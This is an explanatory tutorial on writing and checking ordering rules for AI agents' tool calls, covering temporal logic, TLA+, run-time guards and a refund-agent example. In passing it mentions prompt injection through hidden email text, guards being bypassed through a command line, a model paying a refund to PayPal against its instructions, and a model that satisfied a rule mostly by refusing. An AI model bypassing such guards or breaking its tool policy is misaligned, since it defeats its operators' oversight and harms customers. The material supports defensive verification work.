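# Specifying and verifying the order of an AI agent's actions with temporal logic

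## Ordering rules, and what it means to specify, check, prove or enforce one

An AI agent is a large language model that can use tools, which are functions that get information, for example by reading an email, or change something, for example by sending money. Many safety rules for agents concern the order in which they use their tools. A customer-service agent must confirm who the customer is before it opens an order, and a coding agent must run the tests before it commits code. These rules are ordering constraints, which specify which actions must, or must not, come before or after others. Temporal logic can express them exactly by adding words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport built the specification language TLA+ on one such logic. Once a rule is written exactly, an engineer can search a model of the agent for ways to break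 it, try to prove that there are none, or put a program between the agent and its tools that blocks any call that would break it. People describe any of these as having "formally verified" the agent, but each gives a different result.

### The agent loop and the refund agent

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), turns some of that text into actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives formal rules for this cycle, which has four steps. First, the harness sends the model its context, which consists of the task and the history of tool calls and results so far. Second, if the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments. Third, the tool runs, returns an output and may change its stored data. Fourth,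 the harness appends the output to the context, and the cycle repeats. A reply without a tool call is the final answer and ends the run.

An agent affects the outside world only when it runs a tool, so a bad plan has no effect until then. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) bases its method on the same observation. The observation is a large part of why ordering rules are workable for agents. If an agent can act only through its tools, the sequence of tool calls records everything it did, so nobody has to look inside the model.

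The running example is a shop's refund agent. When a customer writes in, the shop's system opens a numbered refund request, such as R17. The agent has three tools: one approves a refund under the shop's returns policy and records the approval, one checks whether a refund has an approval on record, and one pays the refund. Under the shop's single ordering rule, the agent may pay a refund only after that refund has been approved.

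An agent can approve every request before paying it, or pay R17 twice on one approval, and still keep the rule. The shop also wants to prevent undeserved approvals and double payments, so it needs further rules.

### Why a permission on a single call cannot express the rule

The obvious safeguard is a permission on each tool. *Agentao* (2026), an agent harness, has a function that decides whether to allow a proposed call, prompt a human, or deny it. The function can also read the state of the run, but suppose it had to decide from only the tool, the arguments and a fixed policy.

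In one run, the agent approves refund R17 and then pays £40 for it. In another, it pays the £40 without approving R17 first. The payment call is identical in both runs, so the function must return the same answer. Allowing the call pays an unapproved refund in the second run, while denying it blocks the approved refund in the first. Tighter conditions on the arguments do not help, because the arguments are the same. Prompting a human each time can work, but only because the human looks up the history that the function lacks. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) also uses a refund to show that a call with a valid order number and a valid amount can still be unsafe because the agent made it too early.

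Xiao and colleagues extend the argument to four rules. One allows a refund only after a policy check, another freezes a file after a money-laundering check, and a third caps transfers at two. The fourth requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a fresh confirmation before it sends anything. For each rule, they built a short violating run out of calls that also occur in a compliant run. A guard that looks at one call at a time missed all four violations, while their monitor, which follows the whole sequence, caught all four and raised no alarm on the compliant runs. They acknowledge that the single-call guard fails by construction, so the exercise illustrates a logical point rather than measuring anything. For that reason, it matters little here that two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes software of this kind.

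Giving the permission function a memory solves this problem. The system can keep a list of approved refunds, and the function can check whether R17 is on it. The later methods do essentially the same thing. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, uses this device for the rule "x must equal 1 before it can equal 2". He adds a variable that becomes true once x has equalled 1, which turns the rule about the past into a condition on the present. The memory must still be designed correctly. For example, an approval for R17 must not allow R18. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' calls, lets a reviewer approve one exact call for one use, and marks the permit as used before the tool runs. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another guard for tool calls, covers the case in which an agent does not know whether its first attempt succeeded and tries again. A policy can allow the change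 at most once, however often the agent retries.

The shop should put the rule in the agent's instructions, but that doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it. Kamath and colleagues ran agents on simulated retail and airline service tasks and measured how often they followed the tool-use policies. Without any guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 per cent and GPT-5 scored 83.7 per cent. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The agent's instructions prohibited this, but Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal anyway. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but even a perfect score would cover only the runs that were tested.

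### States, actions, traces and behaviours

*Specifying Concurrent Systems with TLA+* (Lamport, 1999) defines a state as an assignment of values to variables. The main variables for the refund agent are the set of refunds approved so far and the set of refunds paid so far. A third can hold the checking tool's last answer, since what the agent has read also affects what it does next. Whoever writes the specification chooses the variables, and the specification cannot constrain anything they leave out.

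An action is one step that changes the state. Approving R17, for example, adds R17 to the approved set. In TLA+, an action is a formula that relates the state before a step to the state after it, so "approve" covers every possible approval, not just the one for R17.

A trace is the recorded sequence of actions in one run, with their arguments and results. A good run might produce this trace: approve R17, result "recorded"; check R17, result "approved"; pay R17, £40, result "sent". The trace depends on what someone decided to log and when. Barke and Murali describe an agent that hands a resource to a sub-agent. The same run can follow or break the rule, depending on whether the log shows the release before or after the sub-agent's work. The refund agent has the same problem if an approval arrives after the payment call leaves the harness but before the bank moves the money.

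A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. For the run above, it starts with two empty sets, adds R17 to the approved set, then to the paid set, and then repeats that last state for ever. Lamport makes the sequence infinite because a state describes the whole universe, of which the program is a small part. A sequence that ended when the program stopped would describe a universe that had stopped too. Repeating the program's final state allows the rest of the universe to keep changing.

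A specification allows some behaviours and forbids the rest, and a system satisfies a property only if every one of its possible behaviours does. Lamport notes in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that TLA+ cannot express the claim that 99 per cent of behaviours end correctly. Saying that a system satisfies a property is therefore a different kind of claim from a benchmark score, and the two usually cannot be compared.

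### Safety and liveness

"The agent never pays a refund before its approval" is a safety property. A behaviour that violates it does so at an identifiable state, here the one in which R17 appears among the paid refunds while no approval exists, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Lamport defines a safety property as one that a behaviour satisfies if and only if every non-empty finite prefix of the behaviour satisfies it. A finite prefix satisfies the property if repeating its last state forever produces a behaviour that does.

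"The agent eventually pays every refund that it approves" is a liveness property. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it, so no finite record can refute it. Even if refund R17 has been approved but unpaid for a year, the agent could still pay it tomorrow. A shop that wants to catch late payments needs a deadline, such as "within five days". If the state includes the date, the version with the deadline is a safety property, because the record shows any violation by the sixth day.

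The distinction matters when deciding what a guard can guarantee. An agent that does nothing never breaks the refund rule. Tiffany and colleagues say that their own system, which checks tool calls as the agent makes them, provides safety but not liveness. If an attacker hides text in an email that persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call for the guard to refuse. It still makes sense for a beginner to start with safety properties, because in Lamport's experience specifying them catches many more errors than specifying liveness properties.

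### Where the logic came from

In 1977, Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic as a single way to describe the behaviour of both sequential and parallel programs. *TLA+ in Practice and Theory* points out that parallel programs include those that never finish and keep interacting with a user, who can be treated as another process running alongside. An agent talking with a customer fits that description fairly well. The standard descendant of Pnueli's logic is linear temporal logic, or LTL.

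Pnueli's logic was attractive because one formula could, in principle, describe a whole system. Lamport writes that it was ideal for some properties and awkward for others, so people usually paired it with a more traditional description of the system. In the late 1980s, Lamport developed a variant, the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), that made it practical to describe a system with a single formula. Most of a TLA specification is ordinary mathematics that gives a condition on the first state and describes the steps that may follow. By about 1995, he had built the full language, TLA+, around it.

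In TLA+, the system and the property are both formulas, and "the refund agent keeps the rule" means that the system formula implies the property formula. The drawback is that TLA cannot express even "1 before 2" about a variable without an extra variable that records its past values, whereas LTL can state an order directly with "until". Translating the shop's sentence into either notation is a separate task.

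### Five kinds of work behind the words "formally verified"

Someone who claims to have verified the refund agent may have done any of the following.

| What someone did | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an abstract specification | It fixes exactly which behaviours keep the rule and which break it. | It proves nothing about whether the design, or the code, keeps the rule. |
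| Ran a bounded model check | No behaviour of the model breaks the rule within the chosen limits, say two refunds and one agent. | A violation may need a third refund, or may exist only in the code. |
| Wrote a pen-and-paper proof | A human argument supports the rule for any number of refunds. | A slip in the details can survive every reader, and the code may still differ from the model. |
| Completed a mechanised proof | A program has checked every step of the argument, for all the sizes that the theorem covers. | The theorem may state the wrong rule, or assume something that is false of the running system. |
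| Enforced the rule at run time | A gate between agent and tools refuses an unapproved payment during the run itself, whatever the model proposes. | The gate stops only calls that pass through it, relies on a correct record of approvals, and cannot make the agent finish its work. |

A bounded check can find only mistakes that occur within its bounds. For example, a model needs at least two refunds for a check to reveal that an approval for R17 unlocks R18. A model checker covers essentially all executions of a very small instance. Lamport reports that this is very effective at finding errors, though engineers must judge whether the small instance gives enough confidence in the large system. As his own algorithms grew more complicated, he found that the way mathematicians normally write proofs became unreliable, so he devised a more structured style to keep track of the details. Machine-checked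 proofs avoid this problem, but he says in his 2025 book that they take more time than engineers generally have.

Real systems mix these kinds of work, so a claim about a system may be true of only part of the work. *Agenra* includes both a proof by induction about its one-use approvals and a check by an automatic solver. It states that the solver's check considers only a limited number of tool calls and does not cover approvals that arrive at arbitrary moments. In *LEANGUARD*, a proof checker examines all the proofs when someone builds the policy. When the agent proposes a call, compiled rules compare it with a snapshot of the shop's data and a journal of earlier events, and nothing new is proved. The guarantee for a particular payment therefore depends on the snapshot and the journal being right, as well as on the proofs.

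Run-time enforcement also depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook. Tiffany and colleagues assume that every proposed tool call passes through their guard and that nothing can bypass it. This assumption fails if the refund agent also has a general-purpose command line that can reach the payment service, because the agent can then pay R17 without a call passing through the guard.

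## Turning a policy sentence into a temporal formula

The shop's rule that the agent may pay a refund only after that refund has been approved is ambiguous. It doesn't specify whether the agent may rely on an approval that a manager has since withdrawn, or on one that it has already used for an earlier payment. Someone at the shop has to decide both questions to write the rule as a formula.

### Where the rules come from

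Most ordering rules start as written policy. In the simulated retail tasks that Kamath and colleagues used, the policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before it starts any task. They turned this into separate rules for individual tools. Their rule for the tool that opens an order requires an earlier lookup of the customer by email. It also requires that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that the order belongs to that customer. The policy sentence doesn't mention these three conditions, but without them an agent could look up one customer and open another's order.

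A policy covers the dangers its writers thought of, and hazard analysis is a way to look for others. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other high-risk fields to find accidents that can arise from how parts interact, even when no single part fails. The engineer lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then turns each value into a possible loss. She works out what the agent could do to cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to prevent, and writes requirements to prevent them. At the refund desk, the shop values its money, so one loss is money paid on claims that nobody accepted, which the agent would cause by paying before approval.

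Doshi and colleagues use the example of a calendar agent that moves meetings. Attendees want timely notice of changes, so the agent must promptly notify them whenever it updates an event. The paper refines this into a specification that one email to every attendee must directly follow each update, but later restates it without "directly". An agent that updates two meetings and then emails everyone would violate the first version but satisfy the second. The strict version also needs more work before it can become a formula, because if there are two attendees, the second email directly follows the first email rather than the update.

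When they published the proposal, they had built only a model in Alloy, a language for searching small models for violations. They had planned but not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls. Their paper is therefore useful for finding rules, but it offers no evidence about how well those rules work on a running agent.

### The operators

A temporal formula is true or false at a particular step of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The simplest formulas name an action, such as `pay`, which is true at exactly the steps where the agent makes a payment. Larger formulas use the ordinary logical connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⇒), along with temporal operators, which describe when in the trace a formula is true.

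| Operator | Symbol | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G | p is true at this step and at every later one |
| eventually p | F | p is true at this step or at some later one |
| next p | X | p is true at the following step |
| p until q | U | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| p weak until q | W | "p until q" is true, or p is true from now on |
| once p | O | p is true now or was true at some earlier step |
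| p since q | S | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that, up to now |
| previously p | Y | p was true at the step just before |

The last three operators look backwards, and some languages leave them out. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for agents' rules that has only forward-looking operators, but most ordering rules can be written in either direction.

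### Patterns for common rules

Engineers rarely need to write a formula from scratch. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, a catalogue of forms that recur in real specifications, including absence, precedence, response and chains. The table applies these to the refund agent and adds immediate succession.

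| Pattern | Rule in English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | No payment comes before an approval | `¬pay weak until approve`, or `always(pay ⇒ once approve)` |
| Response | A payment follows every approval | `always(approve ⇒ eventually pay)` |
| Absence within a session | The agent pays nothing during a read-only session | `always(start ⇒ (¬pay weak until end))` |
| Immediate succession | The agent writes a log entry directly after every payment | `always(pay ⇒ next log)` |
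| Chain | An identity check and then an approval come before any payment | `always(pay ⇒ once(approve ∧ once identify))` |

The two precedence formulas accept the same traces. The backward-looking one is often easier to extend, because it starts from the payment and describes what must already have happened. It also matches the list of approved refunds that a permission function can keep, because `once approve` is true when the list isn't empty.

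Using "until" instead of "weak until" would be a mistake here, because `¬pay until approve` requires an approval to eventually happen. If a customer asked about opening hours and left, the agent would violate the formula even though it made no payment.

Chains are easy to get wrong. An engineer might split the chain in the table into two precedence rules, "no payment before an approval" and "no approval before an identity check". In one possible run, the agent approves R17 too early, notices, checks the customer's identity, approves R17 again and pays. The chain formula accepts this run because an identity check and then an approval came before the payment, but the pair of rules rejects it because the first approval came before any identity check. The shop may prefer the stricter pair, but it should know that the pair is not equivalent to the chain. Kamath and colleagues also warn that joining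 precedence rules is stricter than requiring a sequence.

Their own method for longer sequences has the opposite weakness, because it can accept a run that doesn't contain the sequence. Their language can require that one call occurs and another occurs later, and they suggest specifying a three-call sequence by stating this for each pair of calls. Suppose the required sequence is an identity check, then an approval, then a payment. The run "approve, identify, pay, approve" doesn't contain this sequence, but it satisfies the requirement for every pair. An identity check comes before an approval, an approval comes before a payment, and an identity check comes before a payment. The method fails because "approve" occurs twice and each pair can use a different occurrence.

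### Five readings of the refund rule

The precedence formula `always(pay ⇒ once approve)` is a first draft of the shop's rule. Its most obvious fault is that it ignores refund numbers, so an approval for R18 unlocks a payment for R17. The repair is to state the rule separately for every refund r:

`always(pay(r) ⇒ once approve(r))`

This version still treats a call to the approval tool as an approval. The tool may have refused, because the customer returned the goods too late, for example. The formula needs an event for the result as well as one for the call. Let `granted(r)` be the step at which the approval tool returns "recorded", and let `pay(r)` be the step at which the payment call leaves the harness:

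`always(pay(r) ⇒ once granted(r))`

Separating the call from its result also handles calls that overlap in time. Suppose the agent sends the approval and payment calls together, so the payment goes out before the approval comes back. A log with a single entry per call might list the approval first, which would make the run look correct. Elkoussy and Perez found that ordering was the weakest point of every model they tested, and they suspect that many of the failures came from models sending calls in parallel that should have been sent in sequence.

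The next question is how long an approval lasts. If a manager can withdraw it, then "once" is too generous, because it accepts an approval from any time in the past. "Since" requires that nothing has cancelled it in the meantime:

`always(pay(r) ⇒ (¬revoked(r) since granted(r)))`

Finally, the shop also wants to stop the agent from paying R17 twice on one approval. It can require that, up to the step before each payment, nobody has withdrawn the latest approval and the agent hasn't already spent it:

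`always(pay(r) ⇒ previously((¬revoked(r) ∧ ¬pay(r)) since granted(r)))`

The formula needs "previously" because the payment being checked would otherwise count as the one that used up the approval. Approvals don't accumulate, so two approvals of R17 in a row still permit only one payment. A shop that never wants to pay the same request twice, even after a new approval, needs the simpler rule `always(pay(r) ⇒ ¬previously once pay(r))`.

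The table applies all five formulas to five faulty runs. In the order they appeared, the formulas require any approval, an approval call for the same refund, a granted approval, an unrevoked approval and a single-use approval.

| Faulty run | Any approval | Same refund | Granted | Unrevoked | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve R18, granted R18, pay R17 | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
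| approve R17, refused R17, pay R17 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| approve R17, pay R17, granted R17 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| approve R17, granted R17, revoked R17, pay R17 | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| approve R17, granted R17, pay R17, pay R17 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The first formula accepts every faulty run. All five formulas accept the ordinary good run, "approve R17, granted R17, pay R17", so a demonstration that uses only that run does not show how they differ.

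### Sessions that end

Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but a customer-service session ends. In LTLf, the variant for finite traces, "always" means "at every step until the end" and "eventually" means "at some step before the end". DECLARE, a business-process language that inspired AgentLTL, uses LTLf.

The difference matters for a rule such as "every open is followed by a close", which requires the agent to close each file that it opens:

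`always(open(f) ⇒ eventually close(f))`

If a rule says that every opened file must later be closed, we can't tell whether the agent has kept it while a file is still open and the session is running. On an infinite behaviour, this rule is a liveness property, which no finite record can refute. But a finished session has no later steps, so a file left open at the end violates the rule. A precedence rule, such as one requiring approval before payment, can be violated before the session ends. The first payment without an approval breaks it, whatever the agent does afterwards.

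An agent language needs a way to handle undecided cases. Elkoussy and Perez wait until the run ends to check "eventually" rules. Kamath and colleagues count an unfinished trace as compliant if at least one continuation would satisfy the specification. They reject requiring every continuation to satisfy it, because almost any run could still violate the specification later. They also add an explicit end event to the trace, so that a checker can test whether stopping now would leave a file open.

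In AgentLTL, `next p` is false at the last step of a run, whatever p is. This suits the rule `always(pay ⇒ next log)`, because an agent that stops straight after a payment has failed to log it. But a forward-looking version of the single-use rule, `always(pay ⇒ next(¬pay weak until approve))`, would reject a valid run just because its last action was a payment.

Someone must also decide what counts as one trace. If a manager approves R17 in Monday's session and the agent pays it in Tuesday's, a trace of Tuesday's session contains the payment but not the approval, so the precedence rule raises a false alarm. A trace that follows R17 across sessions, from request to payment, avoids this because it includes the approval.

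### Two meanings of "before"

Languages built for agents give these formulas friendlier names, but the same name can mean different things in different languages. In AgentLTL, `Before(approve, pay)` means that the first approval call comes before the first payment call, and it is false if either call is missing. Agent-C, the language of Kamath and colleagues, puts the guarded call first, so `Before(pay, …, approve, …)` means that every payment needs an earlier approval. This rule holds if the agent never pays.

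Suppose the agent checks R17, finds no approval on record, tells the customer so and ends the session, as the shop wants. The Agent-C rule accepts this run, but the AgentLTL rule rejects it because neither call occurred. The languages can also differ in the other direction. In the run "approve R17, pay R17, pay R18", AgentLTL accepts because the first approval precedes the first payment. Agent-C rejects the run at R18 if its rule requires the refund numbers to match.

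AgentLTL's definition makes sense for how Elkoussy and Perez use it. They generate their rules from a known correct run and score other runs against it, so a missing call is a mistake. For a safety rule like the shop's, an engineer could write `¬Called(pay) ∨ Before(approve, pay)`, which accepts runs without a payment but still doesn't account for the refund numbers.

Agent-C and AgentLTL give "After" opposite meanings. In Agent-C, `After(open, …, close, …)` requires a close after each open. In AgentLTL, `After(open, close)` requires the first open to come after the first close. Anyone who copies a rule between them by matching names will reverse the required order.

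AgentLTL formally defines `Called(pay)` as true if the agent pays anywhere in the trace, rather than at the current step. Under this definition, `always(Called(pay) ⇒ eventually Called(log))` accepts a run that writes the log first and pays afterwards, because both calls occur somewhere in the trace. Elkoussy and Perez explain a similar formula as if it referred to the current step, so the definition may not match their intention. AgentLTL also allows custom tests that receive the current position, and these can express the rule that a log entry must follow each payment.

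### How well people read formulas

Advocates of formal specifications often argue that people can read them and check that they are right. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found none that had tested them on anyone but the papers' own authors, so they ran a test themselves.

The study included 62 adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification of the blue team's movements in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical thresholds. Participants had to choose one of three answers: every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, some plan could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, as indented English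 text or as decision trees. Participants earned more for correct answers.

Participants averaged 45 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would have given about 33 per cent. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

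Participants were right more often than wrong when a specification guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they had found it. A reviewer of the refund formulas could easily do the same by picturing an approval followed by a payment, seeing that the formula accepts it, and checking no further.

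An expert's approval of a formula is weak evidence that the formula is right, even though the study didn't measure how well people read rules for AI agents. The game was new to everyone, the specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols, and experts in formal methods don't necessarily practise this kind of checking. Siu and colleagues decline to apply the figure directly to real systems.

People seem to do better when they judge one trace at a time. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman and colleagues, reports experiments on LTL with students and researchers. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions about whether a particular trace satisfied a particular formula, and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. The comparison is loose because Greenman's participants had some training in LTL and chose between two answers rather than three. They also made many mistakes when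 translating English into LTL, including missing or superfluous uses of "always" and "eventually", but fewer when translating LTL into English.

### Testing a formula on good and bad traces

An engineer can test a formula much as she would test a program. She first writes short traces and asks the policy's owner, who has not yet seen a formula, to label each one good or bad. She can make bad traces by changing one thing in a good one: the refund number, the result of the approval, the order of two steps or the number of payments. The five faulty runs in the refund table come from such changes.

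Good traces need the same attention, because a formula can be too strict. The set should include a session with no payment, a request that the shop refuses and then approves on appeal, and two refunds handled together, such as "approve R17, approve R18, pay R18, pay R17". A single-use rule that ignores refund numbers would reject the last trace, because it has two payments with no new approval between them.

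Software can supply traces that the engineer would not have thought of. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a project on dangerous situations for automated vehicles, used a tool called STL Debugger, which generates an example that satisfies a given formula. The user often finds that the example isn't what she meant and revises the formula. The researchers found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. Asking for an example that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects also helps, because the policy's owner can then choose by looking at concrete runs instead of formulas.

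A formula must reject at least one bad trace before an engineer has evidence that it checks anything, because a formula that checks nothing also accepts every good trace. If the payment tool is called `issue_refund` and the formula uses `pay_refund`, for example, no step ever matches and the formula accepts everything. Logicians say that such a formula holds vacuously. Elkoussy and Perez found a subtler case when they asked models to locate functions in Python code. Their rule required every name in the answer to appear in some tool's output. When Gemma-4-31B was told to answer only from retrieved evidence or else refuse, the share of its answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6 to 13.1 per cent, but only 3.4 per cent of all its answers both satisfied the rule and were correct. Most of the improvement came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because they mention no names.

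### Letting a language model write the formula

Few shops employ anyone trained in formal logic, so Kamath and colleagues tried having a model translate the policy. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, the list of tools, the available checks on the shop's data and a worked example for one tool, and asked it to write the rules. They used these rules to guard an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, while it served ordinary customers. The agent followed the policy in every task and completed 42.11 per cent of them, the same scores as with the researchers' hand-written rules. Kamath and colleagues conclude that language models can make formal specifications accessible to people without the expertise.

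The test shows only that the generated rules did not get in the way of honest customers. The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which a customer tries to make the agent break the policy, but did not run the generated rules on them. The test could have overlooked a missing check, because a missing check does no harm until someone tries to exploit it.

The paper prints one generated rule beside the handwritten rule for the tool that shows a customer's details. The handwritten rule lets the agent open details only for the customer it has identified. The generated rule, as printed, accepts any customer number once some lookup by email has succeeded. Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct and describe the generated one as longer, with extra checks that rules for other tools already cover.

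Those extra checks rule out almost nothing. They are six "before" rules joined by "or", one each for cancelling an order, returning items and four other actions. An Agent-C "before" rule holds automatically when its guarded call never occurs, so the whole group holds in any session that leaves at least one of the six actions unused. The missing identity check is the more serious problem. The generated rule accepts a trace in which the agent identifies one customer by email and then opens another customer's details, whereas the handwritten rule rejects it.

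## Describing the agent and its surroundings in TLA+

A formula such as `always(pay ⇒ once approve)` can sort good traces from bad ones, but it doesn't specify which traces the refund agent can produce. To specify those, an engineer also has to describe the agent, the shop and the bank. In TLA+, this description is another formula, built from small named pieces.

### The refund agent as a module

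TLA+ specifications come in files called modules. This is a complete one for the refund agent:

```
---------------- MODULE Refund ----------------
CONSTANT Refunds
VARIABLES approved, checked, paid
vars == <<approved, checked, paid>>

Init == /\ approved = {}
        /\ checked = {}
        /\ paid = {}

Approve(r) == /\ approved' = approved \cup {r}
              /\ UNCHANGED <<checked, paid>>

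Check(r) == /\ r \in approved
            /\ checked' = checked \cup {r}
            /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, paid>>

Pay(r) == /\ r \in checked
          /\ paid' = paid \cup {r}
          /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, checked>>

Next == \E r \in Refunds : Approve(r) \/ Check(r) \/ Pay(r)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

PaidIsApproved == paid \subseteq approved
===============================================
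```

Most of this notation is elementary set theory in keyboard characters. `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\in` means "is an element of", `\cup` joins two sets, `\subseteq` means "is a subset of", and `\E` means "there is some". `==` names a formula, while `=` is ordinary equality. A column of `/\` signs is a list of conditions that must all be true.

The `CONSTANT` line declares the set of refund requests without fixing its members, so the same module works for any number of requests. The three variables are also sets. `approved` contains the refunds with an approval on record, `checked` contains those for which the checking tool has returned "approved", and `paid` contains those the agent has paid. `vars` is shorthand for all three variables. `Init` is true only when all three variables are empty.

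In an action such as `Approve(r)`, a variable's name stands for its value before the step, and the name with a prime (`'`) stands for its value after. The first line of `Approve(r)` is true of a step if the new approved set is the old one with r added. `UNCHANGED <<checked, paid>>` is short for `checked' = checked` and `paid' = paid`. Programmers tend to forget this part, because an assignment in a program leaves every other variable unchanged. A formula constrains only the variables it mentions, so without the `UNCHANGED` line an approval could also change the paid set to any value. Lamport warns readers not to take talk of "executing" an action seriously, because an action is a formula and formulas aren't executed.

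`Check(r)` and `Pay(r)` each start with a guard, which is a condition with no primed variables. A step can satisfy `Check(r)` only if r is already approved. An action is "enabled" when the current state allows it. `Next` is true of a step if the step is the approval, check or payment of some refund.

In `Spec`, the box `[]` means "always", and `[Next]_vars` is short for `Next \/ (vars' = vars)`. A behaviour satisfies `Spec` if it starts with three empty sets and every step either satisfies `Next` or leaves all three sets unchanged.

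Steps that change none of the variables are called stuttering steps. Lamport explains why a specification should allow them with the example of a clock that shows only the hour. If the clock is part of a weather station, the temperature sometimes changes while the hour stays the same, so a formula that made every step advance the hour would be false of a working clock. The same applies to the refund agent, because parcels arrive and customers type messages while the three sets stay the same. A check that finds no approval is also a stuttering step here, and after a session ends, every later step is a stuttering step.

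TLA+ accepts only temporal formulas whose truth doesn't change when someone adds or removes stuttering steps. This excludes LTL's "next" operator, so an engineer can't use it to write "a log entry comes directly after every payment". She can instead add a variable `unlogged` that holds the set of payments without a log entry, include it in `vars`, and write `[][unlogged # {} => Log]_vars`, where `#` means "is not equal to" and `Log` is the action that writes the entry. This formula allows only `Log` to change the variables in `vars` while an entry is missing.

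### Remembering the past in a variable

TLA+ has no "once", "since" or "previously" either, so the specification must store any history it needs in its variables. The variable `approved` already does this. As long as nobody can withdraw an approval, `once granted(R17)` means the same as `R17 \in approved`, and the shop's rule becomes the last definition in the module, `paid ⊆ approved`. The formula `Spec => []PaidIsApproved` expresses the claim that this rule is an invariant.

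Sometimes a property depends on history that no variable records. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) shows how to add a variable for that history without changing the system described. The engineer sets the variable's initial value and adds an equation to each action for its new value. The equation can use the old and new values of the other variables, but those variables must never depend on the added one. The added variable is called a history variable, and one use the paper gives is to express "this kind of action must come before that kind" as an invariant. The real system doesn't have to include a history variable, but the shop does have to keep `approved`, because `Check` reads it.

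A variable can also omit part of the history. If the agent pays R17 twice, the second payment adds nothing to `paid`, so it looks like a stuttering step and no property of these three sets can reveal it. A shop that wants to rule out double payments needs to count the payments for each refund instead of using a set.

### When a manager can withdraw an approval

Suppose a manager can withdraw approvals. The engineer adds this action to the module and includes it in `Next`:

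```
Revoke(r) == /\ r \in approved
             /\ approved' = approved \ {r}
             /\ UNCHANGED <<checked, paid>>
```

The backslash removes r from the set. In one possible run, the agent approves R17, checks it and pays it, and a week later the manager withdraws the approval. The agent kept the rule, because R17 was approved when it made the payment. But in the last state R17 is in `paid` and not in `approved`, so `PaidIsApproved` is false. This happens because the invariant compares the two sets at every moment, while the rule applies only when the agent pays.

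One tempting repair is a second set that holds every refund ever approved and never shrinks. That would bring back the "once" reading of the rule, and the shop wants the "since" reading. The property has to describe a step:

```
PayOnlyApproved == [][(paid' \ paid) \subseteq approved]_vars
```

The expression `paid' \ paid` is the set of refunds the step added to `paid`. The formula is true if every newly paid refund is approved in the state where the step begins. A condition on steps with "always" in front of it is called an action property. The late withdrawal satisfies this property because that step adds nothing to `paid`.

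The module with `Revoke` does not satisfy it, because an approval can disappear between the check and the payment. A model checker will find a run where this happens.

If a tool accepts only invariants, a history variable gives the same result. The variable `bad` starts empty, and each step adds any refund that is newly paid but not approved. The rule is then the invariant `bad = {}`.

### The language model as a free choice

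The module represents the language model only as a choice between actions. In any state, `Next` allows every approval, every check of an approved refund and every payment of a checked one, and assigns no probabilities to them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, describes the same approach as treating the model as a "non-deterministic oracle". The module's behaviours include those of a sensible agent, a confused one, and one that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. A property that holds for every behaviour doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so the shop can switch models without repeating the analysis.

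*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses this idea to verify the software around a model. The proof treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action the software's interface allows, and the software must be safe whichever action it returns. The safety condition covers the state before a step, the action, its external effect and the state after. An invariant is the special case that ignores the action and its effect. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and proved limits on which files an agent reads, which tools it calls and how many steps it takes. None of these limits concerns the order of actions, but an engineer could write an ordering rule in the same form.

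The model can propose any call, but the guard `r \in checked` in `Pay(r)` prevents the agent in the refund module from paying an unchecked refund. Without the guard, the first step could pay R17. The guard is an assumption about software. A real model can request payment of R17 at any time, so the module describes the real system only if the payment tool, or a gate in front of it, refuses the request until a check has succeeded. If only a sentence in the prompt stops the real agent, the guard doesn't belong in the module, because it would assume that the agent obeys its prompt, which the shop doesn't want to rely on.

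The engineer can show this division more clearly with two actions, one in which the model proposes any call and another in which the harness runs or refuses it. Refused calls leave the three sets unchanged, so this longer version allows the same changes to those sets as the short module.

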